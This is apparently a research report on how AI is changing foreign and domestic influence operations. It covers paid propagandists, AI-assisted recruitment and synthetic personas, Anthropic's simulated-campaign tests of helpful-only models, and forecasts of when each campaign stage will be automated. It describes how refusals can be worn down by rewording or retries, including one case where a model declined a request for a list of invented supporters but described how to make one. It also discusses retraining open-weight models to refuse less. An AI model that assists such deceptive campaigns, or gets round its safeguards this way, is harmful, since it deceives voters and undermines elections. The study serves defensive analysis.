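Paying people is simpler than deceiving them. Forbidden Stories reports that Africa Politology, the Russian influence organization, recruited hundreds of journalists to repeat its talking points. One of them, Ephrem Yalike in the Central African Republic, received $50 per article and earned more from three articles than from a usual month's work. The organization's South African influencers got about three times as much per post on X.

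AI can eliminate only the part of these payments that covers writing. If that part is $15, the price one Chinese content firm charges for an article, eliminating it would save 30 percent of Yalike's fee but less than 1 percent of the price of the $2,500 article in Argentina.

Sponsors also pay for political connections. According to leaked documents, a Russian agent and his translator met the secretary general of South Africa's African National Congress at a Johannesburg hotel in December 2024. Forbidden Stories reports that one of the secretary general's advisers allegedly received $3,000 a month in early 2025. AI could now do the translator's job, but sponsors still need people who have political connections.

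Some of the organization's work had to be done in person. It took credit for a banner against support for Ukraine at an Argentine football match in August 2024. Peruchon and Layan (2026) report that it also used a youth conference in Mali that year to push Chad, Guinea and Senegal toward an alliance of pro-Russian governments. None of the three had joined by March 2026.

Real people can also expose their employers. Yalike's Russian employers suspected him of being a mole and threatened his life. He fled the country and told reporters what he had seen over two and a half years. If software could provide the same access, a sponsor would have good reason to prefer it.

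The money may also explain why foreign sponsors have done better than the access view implies. That view expects domestic sponsors to gain the most from AI. People abroad ran all or most of the three operations that reached Category Four in 2026, while the one-person domestic operations in Bangladesh and Kenya reached Categories Three and One. This evidence is weak because there are only five cases, and a well-connected ruling party may never need a service that would report it.

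### What AI can already do

Finding, approaching and writing for suitable people no longer takes many staff. In the attempt to recruit informants in Syria, Claude scored candidates by how approachable they seemed, and the recruiter offered them payment. In another case, ChatGPT users who were probably in China had it draft emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI found no evidence of replies and could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails.

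| Case | What AI did | What still took real people or outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Godsin articles | Wrote articles | Editors who ran them or sold the space |
| Burke Institute | Wrote promotional posts and produced invented analysts | Scholars whose names and work the site used, and perhaps representatives in Israel |
| UAE-directed operation | Wrote testimony, reports and profiles | Two named speakers |
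| Recruitment in Syria | Assessed candidates, then drafted and translated messages | A recruiter, and informants with access to the armed units |

In the first two cases, not everyone in the last column had to agree to help. Some editors may not have known that Godsin was invented, and the scholars did not know that the institute was using their names. An operation can therefore deceive people instead of getting their consent when it needs only their names or space in a publication. Deception is less useful when someone has to keep cooperating, because an informant who reports every week has many chances to become suspicious.

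### Possible substitutes for real people

Synthetic influencers could replace intermediaries who mainly supply an audience. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* describes 31 Instagram accounts whose operators posed as American activists, students and graphic designers. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of them, so they averaged at least 2,500 followers each. That is modest for an influencer, and some followers may be fake. Still, the invented people had far more success than the Burke Institute's analysts. They posted memes, which people can enjoy without caring who made them. The AI-generated pro-Trump influencers on TikTok had even larger followings.

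The MEK-aligned operation tried the same approach with AI-generated spokespeople, who had Persian voices and looked like ordinary Iranians, to promote its leader's political program. Anthropic couldn't confirm how much real engagement the network's accounts drew. A synthetic spokesperson is a poor replacement for a trusted local figure because it has no neighbors or colleagues who can vouch for it.

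Video calls may become less reliable as proof that someone is real. One of the accounts behind the consultation emails asked ChatGPT how to install software that swaps faces in live video. Such software could help an impostor get through an online interview, but not an in-person meeting.

Automated pitching would help a broad campaign more than a narrow one. Al Jazeera's *The ‘ghost reporters’ writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa* reports that in 2022 the editor of a Togolese news site asked a newspaper in Burkina Faso on what terms it would publish a finished article. An AI agent could write that message, but the newspaper might be less interested if it came from a stranger. None of the cases here shows an agent pitching to editors by itself, and OpenAI couldn't establish how Trolling Stone's articles reached the outlets that ran them.

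Suppose 1 percent of editors would publish an article by an invented expert. A person who pitches to 100 outlets would place one article, and an AI agent that pitches to 5,000 would place 50. The extra articles would help an operation that wants coverage across a continent, but they would hardly help the power cable campaign, because there may be only one newspaper that people in the fishing towns read.

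More publications also give people more chances to discover that the author is fake. If each publication has a 2 percent chance of leading somebody to check and expose the author, the chance of exposure after 77 publications is 1 − 0.98⁷⁷, or 79 percent. An operation could use a new name for every article, but then it would have no publication record with which to impress editors.

Some operations don't need to persuade an editor. A Russian network described by Meta placed favorable articles about the presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev on American sites that publish for a fee. It also promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him, benefiting from the outlets' reputations without needing their cooperation. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes an Israeli-funded institute that published more than 100 AI-written essays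 in less than a month, apparently for chatbots to find. If chatbots rely on such essays, the operation reaches an audience without a human editor, but the article doesn't measure how often they do.

The access view is weakest for errands that people can be hired online to do, since the Internet Research Agency was already recruiting through invented Americans in 2016. Meta linked the network aimed at France and Africa to foreign freelancers, who were probably working for Russians. Another Russian network overlapped with one that had staged stunts in Germany and France.

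There is still little evidence that AI agents can do this hiring alone. None of Anthropic's nine influence cases describes an agent that recruited a stranger for a physical task, and OpenAI found no sign that Rybar's proposal for local agents had led to any activity. In the Syrian case, a person directed the approach with Claude's help, and Anthropic doesn't report that any target became an informant. An agent that could find, pay and supervise people for simple errands would save a sponsor the recruiter's wages, but a person would still have to accept each errand and carry it out.

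## Tests of AI agents running a whole campaign

In the live operations described so far, people connected the stages, so these cases don't show how far an AI agent would get with a whole campaign. Anthropic has tested this since April 2026 by having its models run simulated campaigns. In the first version of the test, the best model met about half of the criteria for success. By September, a newer model scored close to the maximum on a harder version, and Anthropic thought the test could no longer establish how far an agent would get.

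### The first results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, introduced the test. The model worked as an agent on simulated social media platforms, where moderation and opposition to its posts could obstruct the campaign. In one scenario, a user told it to fake a grassroots movement to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the other, it had to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages suited to each group's culture. Each scenario had 70 success criteria, and the score was the average share the model met.

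Anthropic used *helpful-only* versions of its models, which get less of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses scores close to zero however capable it is, so testing the ordinary versions would have shown little about what the models can do.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% | 51% |
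| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% | 38% |

According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, both new models, completed more than half of the tasks. Mythos Preview met about 71 of the 140 criteria across both scenarios, just over half.

These percentages don't show how much labor a model could save, because one criterion may represent far more work than another. Suppose each of the 42 or so criteria Mythos Preview met on voter suppression would take a person half an hour, and each of the 28 it missed would take ten hours. The model would replace about 7 percent of the labor. If the criteria it met took ten hours each and the ones it missed took half an hour, it would replace about 97 percent.

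Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview needed "substantial human direction for most operational steps", and outside evaluators' results were consistent with this. According to Anthropic, the model on its own couldn't effectively manage personas and networks of accounts, coordinate the delivery of content, or manipulate individuals at scale. Those tasks belong to the accounts, distribution and conversation stages. They appear to include some of the most laborious work, since making personas credible took most of the staff's effort at the Internet Research Agency.

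The scores could also understate what the model can do. The helpful-only version may still have been somewhat reluctant, and an operation with good programmers might give the model better tools than the test did.

### A harder version

Anthropic substantially revised the test in July, when it released Claude Opus 5, because platform defenses and real operators' methods had become more sophisticated. The model now has to obtain a phone number and an email address to open an account. It can read replies to its posts, and the user may change the campaign's objective halfway through. The difficulty levels, which used to differ in how much the platforms obstructed the campaign, now differ in the number of personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. Each campaign runs for several simulated weeks.

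Anthropic also now has each model attempt each scenario eight times at each difficulty level, up from three, and reports the median score at the hardest level, out of 32 points. It retested three of its models released before Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, added the highest scores in this table.

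| Helpful-only model | Reported | Voter suppression (of 32) | Domestic polarization (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos Preview's 59.5 percent is not directly comparable with Mythos 5.1's 29.5 points, or 92 percent, because neither the July nor the September table includes Mythos Preview, so no model links the April results to the later ones. The revision also affected the two scenarios differently. All three models in the April table did worse on polarization than on voter suppression, whereas three of the five models in the new table did better on polarization.

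Within the new series, Mythos 5.1 scored 5.5 points higher on voter suppression and 5 points higher on polarization than Mythos 5, which had come out less than three months earlier. Anthropic doesn't report how much results varied across the eight attempts, so small gaps, such as Opus 4.8's half-point lead over Mythos 5 on polarization, may be due to chance. Gains of at least five points in both scenarios are much less likely to be.

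Anthropic's written assessments moved in the same direction. In July, it judged Opus 5 "well below" the capability needed to run an autonomous operation and expected it to need substantial human direction for "many" steps, compared with "most" for Mythos Preview. In September, it credited Mythos 5.1 with "operational capability in running influence campaigns", though not with proven effectiveness against real people. Three weeks later, also in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1.

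The record may have changed again since then. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and the model's system card covers influence campaigns, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Whether Mythos 5.1 reached Tier 2

Anthropic has two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of a campaign that would normally require several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run deceptive operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10 percent human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust on its own, and to manipulate people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

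The 10 percent limit for Tier 2 is hard to apply because the definition leaves out what it is a percentage of. The Kenyan user made one request for every 50 posts, which is 2 percent and well within the limit if each post counts as one unit of work. But the same user made nearly all of the decisions about what to argue, so the operation far exceeds the limit if the percentage is of decisions.

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive for two reasons. First, the test appears saturated, meaning that the model scores too near the top for the test to separate levels of ability around the threshold. Second, Claude models played the social media users whom the campaign targeted, so the test could show how Mythos 5.1 behaves when it tries to win someone's trust, but not whether a person would trust it.

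"Inconclusive" is a fair verdict on the definition as a whole, but the evidence about operations is stronger than that. Even though the test has no hard tasks left, Mythos 5.1's high score suggests that it can do most of the operational work, at least in simulation. Saturation is a bigger problem for measuring later models. Mythos 5.1 had only 2.5 points left to gain in one scenario and 3.5 in the other, so the test couldn't register another improvement as large as the last one.

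Anthropic doesn't publish the range of scores it associates with Tier 2, so it is also unclear where the threshold lies. If Opus 5 was outside that range, the range for polarization must begin between 26 and 28.5 points. That is a small gap between a model "well below" autonomy and one that may have reached it. Perhaps Anthropic gives more weight to voter suppression, where the gap was six points, or perhaps the few points Opus 5 missed were for tasks a campaign can't do without. Readers outside the company can't easily tell, because Anthropic designed the test, ran it and interpreted the scores.

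Experiments with real people provide some of the missing evidence on interpersonal ability. In a small study by Gressel and colleagues, volunteers trusted an AI agent more than a human operator, which is close to what Anthropic means by exploiting trust. The evidence on long-term manipulation is weaker. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded within months, and nobody knows whether continued conversation would sustain them.

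Anthropic is developing a test meant to be more realistic. It would be most useful if it included human volunteers, who could consent to an experiment on persuasion without knowing which of their contacts were artificial.

### Why refusals offer limited protection

According to Anthropic, the ordinary versions of these models had a completion rate near zero in April because they generally refused at the outset, and the fully trained models tested in July and September also refused. Both scenarios make the campaign's purpose obvious. Claude did a lot of work for the real operations that Anthropic caught because many of their requests, such as one for a batch of posts praising an energy minister, looked more ordinary.

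Longer conversations are a better test of this than single requests. When Anthropic simulated conversations that followed an influence operation's tactics step by step, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 percent. A separate test introduced in July uses 12 election scenarios, each run ten times, in which a simulated user gradually asks for more. Anthropic found that Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91 percent of these conversations and Mythos 5.1 in 90 percent. By comparison, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmful response to only about one in 300 single requests about elections.

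A model can fail these tests without giving the user everything they wanted. In one case Anthropic describes, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 kept declining to write the list, but in doing so it described how someone could make one.

Still, a failure rate of one in ten is high when users can try again. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But each attempt also gives the company another chance to notice the user and ban the account, so refusals are more useful combined with monitoring than alone.

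Newer models are sometimes less careful than older ones. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 was less careful than Opus 5 about influence operations in longer conversations, and it was also better at running them in the simulation. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify.

None of this protects against someone who uses an open-weight model, as the Chinese "cyber special operations" unit claimed to do. Such a user can retrain the model to refuse less or choose one that seldom refuses. They can also try again as often as they like without risking a ban.

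For these users, the helpful-only scores are a better guide than the refusal rates if the open-weight model is about as capable as the Claude model in the table. Anthropic's published tables for this test include only its own models, so they don't show how close any open-weight model has come.

### What a simulated campaign leaves out

The test covers some of the six stages much better than others:

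| Stage | What the simulation includes | What a real operation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and supervision | A user who sets the aim and may change it | A sponsor who has to trust the agent and answer for its mistakes |
| Content | Messages tailored to different groups | Readers who notice errors about their own town or politics |
| Accounts | Phone numbers, email addresses, bans and posting limits | Investigators who look for links between accounts |
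| Distribution | Posting on several platforms and tracking the results | Competition for people's attention |
| Conversation with targets | Replies from users played by Claude | People who ignore messages or become suspicious |
| Access through real people | Nothing that Anthropic describes | Editors, influencers and speakers who have to cooperate |

The last row matters most for an operation's likely results. The tools Anthropic mentions are for creating or acquiring accounts, posting, and measuring the response. None is for pitching an article to an editor or paying an influencer. Yet the three Category Four operations of 2026 owed their reach to a radio station or established news sites, not to fake accounts. A model could therefore get all 32 points by running the kind of campaign that usually fails.

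People who hold the reach view could accept a perfect score without changing their minds, because the simulated users presumably read what they receive. When a campaign chatbot texted Wisconsin voters in 2026, only about 1 percent replied. Claude may also be easier to persuade than a person, particularly when another Claude model chooses the arguments, or harder if it is better at recognizing propaganda. The academic simulation *IO Factory* has the same weakness, so even if the two simulations agreed, both could be wrong about how people would respond.

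The simulated defenses are probably too predictable. Anthropic modeled the bans and posting limits on those of real platforms, and the agent has to keep the campaign going despite them. But real investigators can change their methods once they understand how a network behaves. An agent that replaces banned accounts efficiently might still lose all the replacements at once if an investigator works out what they have in common.

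Another difference is that the campaign's weeks are simulated. Over real weeks, events can make the agent's instructions outdated, and rare mistakes add up. For example, 100 personas that each post three times a day for six weeks publish 12,600 posts. If one post in 1,000 is out of character, such as a schoolteacher mentioning an office job, about 13 such posts appear, and any of them could lead a neighbor to question the persona. A shorter test with a few personas might produce none. A person could review the posts, but 12,600 reviews would take 140 hours at the midpoint speed in Musser's cost analysis, and the point of using an agent is to avoid that kind of labor.

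The scores also lack a human comparison, so nobody knows how the staff of the Internet Research Agency, for example, would have done on the same scenarios. If experienced operators typically scored 25 points, Mythos 5.1 would already be better than they are at this kind of work, but if they scored 32, the points it still misses might be for tasks that need a person. Anthropic could find out by paying a human team to run the same simulated campaigns, which would expose no real audience to propaganda. Recording the team's hours would also show which criteria take the most work, and so how much labor a score of 29.5 replaces.

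## How long each kind of human work is likely to last

A high score in a simulated campaign shows what an AI agent can do, but real operations may take years to hand the work over to one. A forecast therefore needs two dates for each stage. The *first report* is when somebody publicly describes an operation that does the stage without routine human work. The *majority date* is when more than half of the operations newly reported over twelve months do so, counting only those that include the stage and that investigators describe in enough detail to judge.

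Routine work is anything people repeat for each account, conversation, placement or batch of posts, including checking the results. Setting up the software and choosing the cause don't count. The test is stricter for planning and supervision. People may supply a goal, a budget and some limits at the start, but after that they may step in only when something goes wrong. For access through real people, only the staff's work counts, since an editor or speaker has to take part by definition.

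The dates below are this report's own estimates, made on December 5, 2026. Each estimate is a median, followed by an 80 percent range in parentheses.

| Stage | First report | Majority date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | **Already happened**, by September 2026 | Early 2028 (mid-2027 to 2031) | Models write well enough, but many sponsors still want people to approve the text |
| Distribution | **Already happened** for scheduled posting, by September 2026 | Mid-2028 (late 2027 to 2032) | Software can post on a schedule, but people still choose and buy many placements |
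| Conversation with targets | **Probably happened**, but unconfirmed. Clear case by mid-2027 (early 2027 to end of 2028) | 2029 (2028 to 2034) | Agents can hold the conversations, but few operations have tried |
| Accounts | **Partly happened**. Full case by mid-2027 (early 2027 to 2029) | 2029 (2028 to 2036) | Most known networks are small enough to run by hand, and platforms keep removing accounts |
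| Planning and supervision | Early 2028 (mid-2027 to 2032) | 2032 (2029 to after 2045) | Sponsors want control |
| Access through real people | Mid-2028 (mid-2027 to 2033) | 2035 (2030 to after 2045) | The people approached can refuse, and some work has to happen in person |

An operation can qualify without reaching a wider audience, as the Bangladeshi fake news system apparently did.

### Where reported operations stand now

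The nine influence operations that Anthropic described in September 2026 give a rough starting point. This is how they compare with the definition of each stage:

| Stage | No routine human work | Partly, or too little detail to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Content | French agency, Bangladeshi system | Malaysian platform, MEK-aligned operation |
| Distribution | Bangladeshi system | French agency, Malaysian platform, MEK-aligned operation |
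| Conversation with targets | None | MEK-aligned operation |
| Accounts | None | Malaysian platform, MEK-aligned operation |
| Planning and supervision | None | None |
| Access through real people | None | None |

Some of these judgments are close calls. The MEK-aligned operation used an automated pipeline to coordinate posts across networks of Instagram accounts, but people still reviewed material. Anthropic doesn't say who opened the Malaysian platform's accounts or replaced the ones X removed.

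Only two of the nine clearly qualify on content, even though DC Weekly began rewriting articles with AI in September 2023. The true share is probably even lower, because Anthropic publishes its most novel cases.

### What AI agents can do

METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures their ability with a *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that an agent completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon *m* months after November 2026 will be:

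*horizon in hours = 27 × 2^(m ÷ 3.6)*

After a year it would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

Errors in the measured time horizons matter less than their size suggests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. At the current growth rate, an error of that size would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

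The trend is less certain to hold for longer tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. At Musser's midpoint speed, writing 10,000 posts is likewise a task of about four minutes done 10,000 times. That is why routine writing came within AI models' range years ago and why longer horizons hardly affect it. Longer horizons matter much more for running a campaign over several weeks, when each decision depends on the results of earlier ones.

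Results on software tasks probably overstate progress on that kind of work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents' results also dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

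Training widens the gap because developers can reward a model automatically when a program can check its answer, which lets them give it a great deal of practice at coding and math. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in those two fields and may not extend to others. In the power cable example, no program can check whether attacking a popular mayor will turn the fishing towns against the cable or against the campaign. Distribution is a partial exception because platforms count views and clicks within hours, but those counts are a poor guide to influence.

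METR has started to test judgment directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR had models design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff found useful. But newer models were "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Choosing a campaign's themes is more like designing an evaluation than fixing code, so AI may replace a manager's judgment later than a programmer's, but perhaps not many years later.

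Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons on real work would take about a year and a half to grow 33-fold at METR's doubling rate, or three years at half that rate. Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly than METR's rate.

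That may be too pessimistic for influence operations. Staff at an AI company may give a model problems that nobody can solve, which would shorten its measured horizon. An operation can also tolerate more mistakes than a research project, because most bad posts go unnoticed.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A sponsor who wants secrecy, or whom AI companies keep banning, has to wait until an open-weight model is good enough. Published estimates of the wait vary with the kind of task:

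| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Epoch AI's general figure for the lag is the shortest, and its *Open-weight models* gives a longer one for cyber ability. *How far behind are open models?* finds a difference between public and private tests, which may mean that open-weight models do better on questions their makers could have seen. If so, the private results are a better guide to unfamiliar work.

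The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a larger gap on longer tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model was about four months behind the frontier on separate cyber tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence because it used only a few simulations. Still, an influence campaign is also a long sequence of steps, so seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for influence work, with a range of four to ten.

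Claude Mythos 5.1 scored near the maximum in Anthropic's simulated campaigns. An open-weight model could match it on this kind of work by the middle of 2027. A seven-month lag would put the match in April, with a range from January to July.

Cost is unlikely to delay anyone much. One run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed model, $46 with the best open-weight model and $1.19 with a weaker one. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the best models from a year or less earlier, so even someone who can't rent large computers won't have to wait long for similar capabilities.

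Bans already push some users toward open-weight models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that the company had seen users switch when its enforcement caused too much friction. For instance, a consultant built a surveillance platform with Claude, and Mali's government ended up running it locally with other models. Such moves also hide the work from AI companies, so the first fully automated operation could happen long before anyone reports one.

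The lag matters less to operators who can keep accessing closed models. All nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none used the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. They evidently did not need the best model available, and most were probably limited by how they chose to use the model they had.

### What cyber operations suggest about adoption

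Cyberattacks offer the best comparison for how fast criminals and governments adopt AI agents. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had used Claude to carry out largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated, from intelligence services to individuals, was working this way. AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the cyber operations in that report.

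In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. A group in China had 13 agents collecting documents on a schedule, unsupervised. Anyone can download ready-made software for coordinating such agents, which presumably helped the method spread.

A majority of all attackers would take at least ten months, because Anthropic selected the cases and its majority includes operations in which a person made each targeting decision. People also kept control of what mattered most to them: choosing targets, deciding how to make money from the results, and reviewing what the agents had stolen. Anthropic adds that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

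Influence operations could in some respects adopt agents faster than hacking operations. Writing and posting take less skill than breaking into a network, and a failed post has almost no consequences for the operator. Advertising firms already have much of the software needed, and in two of Anthropic's nine cases an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary business.

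There are stronger reasons to expect slower adoption. The owner of an agent running an influence operation can't easily tell whether it does better than the staff, because it gets no clear signal of success. A hacker's agent, by contrast, can tell at once whether a stolen password works, and the data it steals has a price. Many influence operations would also save little of their total budget by using agents, as Africa Politology's spending shows, or have so few accounts that one person can manage them.

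Experience so far supports the slower estimate. Eighteen months after Anthropic first reported Claude making decisions for a network of personas, only two of the nine new cases it reported had even partly automated the accounts stage. Autonomous cyberattacks, by comparison, had spread to every class of attacker within ten months.

For the four stages that software can already do at least partly, the forecasts therefore use a lag of 16 months to about two years between the first report and the majority date. For content and distribution, the lag starts in September 2026. These lags include the wait for open-weight models, so the forecasts don't add another seven months for it.

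### Planning and supervision, worked through

Planning is the stage where agents' ability on long tasks matters most. The time until an agent can do it is:

*months from November 2026 = d × log₂(t × g ÷ 27)*

*d* is the doubling time in months, and *t* is the length in hours of the longest piece of the work that can't be split into independent parts. The gap *g* is the horizon on software divided by the horizon on this kind of work.

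A full-time manager would spend 240 hours on a six-week campaign. Some of that time goes to separate approvals, so I assume *t* is 80 hours. I also assume *g* is 10, lower than Naam's 33, because a campaign can survive more mistakes. With *d* at 3.6, the estimate is 17.6 months, or May 2028.

Somebody then has to try it, and investigators have to notice and publish their findings. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered activity the company had disrupted about one to nine months earlier, so six months is a fair allowance for these steps. The first report would then come in November 2028.

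Simulations suggest a much earlier date. In Olejnik's *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, an AI manager and AI operators ran a campaign from start to finish on a simulated platform after people had specified what it should try to influence. Anthropic's September 2026 results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also suggest an earlier date. If these abilities carry over fully to real platforms, the only remaining delay is the six months allowed for someone to try such a campaign and for it to be reported, so the first report could come in March 2027.

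Neither method is clearly better, because the horizon method relies on a guess about *g* and the simulations leave out real audiences and investigators. The midpoint between the two dates is January 2028, listed in the forecast table as early 2028.

The late end of the range, April 2032, rests on less favorable assumptions. If nobody can split the 240 hours, the gap is 33 and horizons on this work double only every 7.2 months, an agent will need 59 months, until October 2031. Another six months allows time for someone to try it and for the case to be reported. At the early end, one person with a simple aim might tell an agent to support a party until election day and let it run without supervision. A report of such a case could appear by mid-2027.

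The date when most operations hand over these decisions depends more on sponsors than on models. In cyber operations, people kept choosing the targets and reviewing the results, so there is no example of most attackers handing over these decisions. The forecast allows four years after the first report, partly because small private firms have less reason than government departments to keep managers. The range extends past 2045 because sponsors may never want to give up approval, however capable agents become.

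The same approach gives a later majority date for access through real people. A first report would only require an agent that pays websites to publish articles, which today's models could probably do. But to reach the majority date, most sponsors would have to trust an agent to negotiate with influencers and officials, who can walk away or talk to reporters. A sponsor may also need someone to attend a meeting in person.

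### What would change the dates

The next table shows how the median majority dates would move under three different assumptions. These dates are also this report's estimates and are rougher than the main forecast.

| Stage | Main forecast | Much stronger identity checks | Models stop improving now | Sponsors keep staff by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Early 2028 | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 | 2031 |
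| Distribution | Mid-2028 | 2030 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Conversation with targets | 2029 | 2032 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Accounts | 2029 | 2034 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Planning and supervision | 2032 | 2032 | After 2040 | After 2045 |
| Access through real people | 2035 | 2035 | After 2040 | After 2045 |

If the large platforms tied every account to one verified person, somebody in an operation would have to find and pay real people to lend or sell their identities. That would delay automation of the accounts stage by perhaps five years, and of the distribution and conversation that depend on those accounts by perhaps two or three. It would not affect articles on an operation's own websites. The delay could be shorter if agents learn to recruit the people or get past the checks. One criminal in Anthropic's September report had already automated some identity-verification steps on financial and shopping sites.

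If AI models stopped improving today, the expected dates for automating content and distribution would hardly change, because current models already do this work in some operations. Open-weight models would still catch up with today's closed models by about July 2027. Automation of planning and access would be delayed by many years, since better software around the same models can make up for only some of their mistakes. The most recent doubling times show no sign of such a stall.

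If state agencies chose to keep their writers and operators, most operations would take longer to automate each stage. The first reports of automation would still come at about the same time, because they require only one sponsor willing to let software do the work.

If sponsors insist on approving each article, the content stage would still involve routine human work even if AI did all the writing. The majority date for content could then slip past 2031 even if AI were capable enough by then. Approving 1,000 articles a month takes far less work than writing them, so the forecast understates how much labor AI will have replaced by any given date.

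### How other forecasts compare

Published forecasts on AI and influence operations have mostly been about whether anyone would use AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any of Meta's 2023 threat reports would indicate that an operation may have used a language model. On Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023), 64 forecasters gave a 66 percent chance that Meta would report such activity aimed at the 2024 US presidential election. Neither question separates the six stages or covers when people will stop doing the work.

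Forecasters have also disagreed about how fast change will come. The RAND Forecasting Initiative compared two groups on six questions about AI and disinformation, some with deadlines in mid-2024. On all six, forecasters on the INFER platform gave lower probabilities than the Phoenix participants, both for new uses of AI and for measures against it. The INFER forecasters seemed to expect gradual change, which fits the long gaps between first reports and majority dates better than a sudden switch would.

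Researchers mostly avoid giving dates. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues don't say when fully autonomous operations will arrive, and Meta doesn't say when defenders will lose their advantage.

The old forecasting questions provide one check on the adoption lag. Metaculus opened its question in June 2023, when it was uncertain whether Meta would report AI use by such a network. By August 2026, 38 months later, every network in Meta's latest report used generative AI in some form. Giving up routine human work is a much bigger step than using AI for a profile photo, but today's tools are far better than those of 2023. A lag of about two years assumes that better tools will slightly more than make up for the bigger step.

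## Signs that human work is no longer the limit

Press reports will be a poor guide to whether the forecast dates are right, because a story about a huge bot network seldom shows how many people ran it or whether anybody listened. Seven of the nine indicators below track whether people still do the work. The other two track whether replacing them improved the results, since an operation could dismiss all its writers and still reach no one. No standard thresholds exist, so the ones here are judgments, set above anything in the cases published by December 2026.

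### Whether people still do the work

| Indicator | Who can see it | Level in 2026 | Change that would count | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts or outlets per operator | Platforms see accounts; leaks, courts and former staff reveal people | About 70 sites and 320 X accounts behind one Claude account, staff unknown | One person runs 1,000 active personas for six months | Hidden colleagues, dormant accounts, simple scripts |
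| Share of output from standing instructions | AI companies | Routine in several operations, no published share | 90% for three months, with nobody approving the output | People check the work where the AI company can't see it |
| Time from a news event to matching posts in several languages | Platforms, outside researchers | No published figure | A median under 15 minutes in five languages, over 20 unexpected events | Night shifts, automatic translation of a single post |
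| Activity outside office hours | AI companies see instructions; platforms see posts | Some operators keep office hours | Work continues unchanged through nights and holidays for three months | Scheduled posts, shifts, staff in other time zones |
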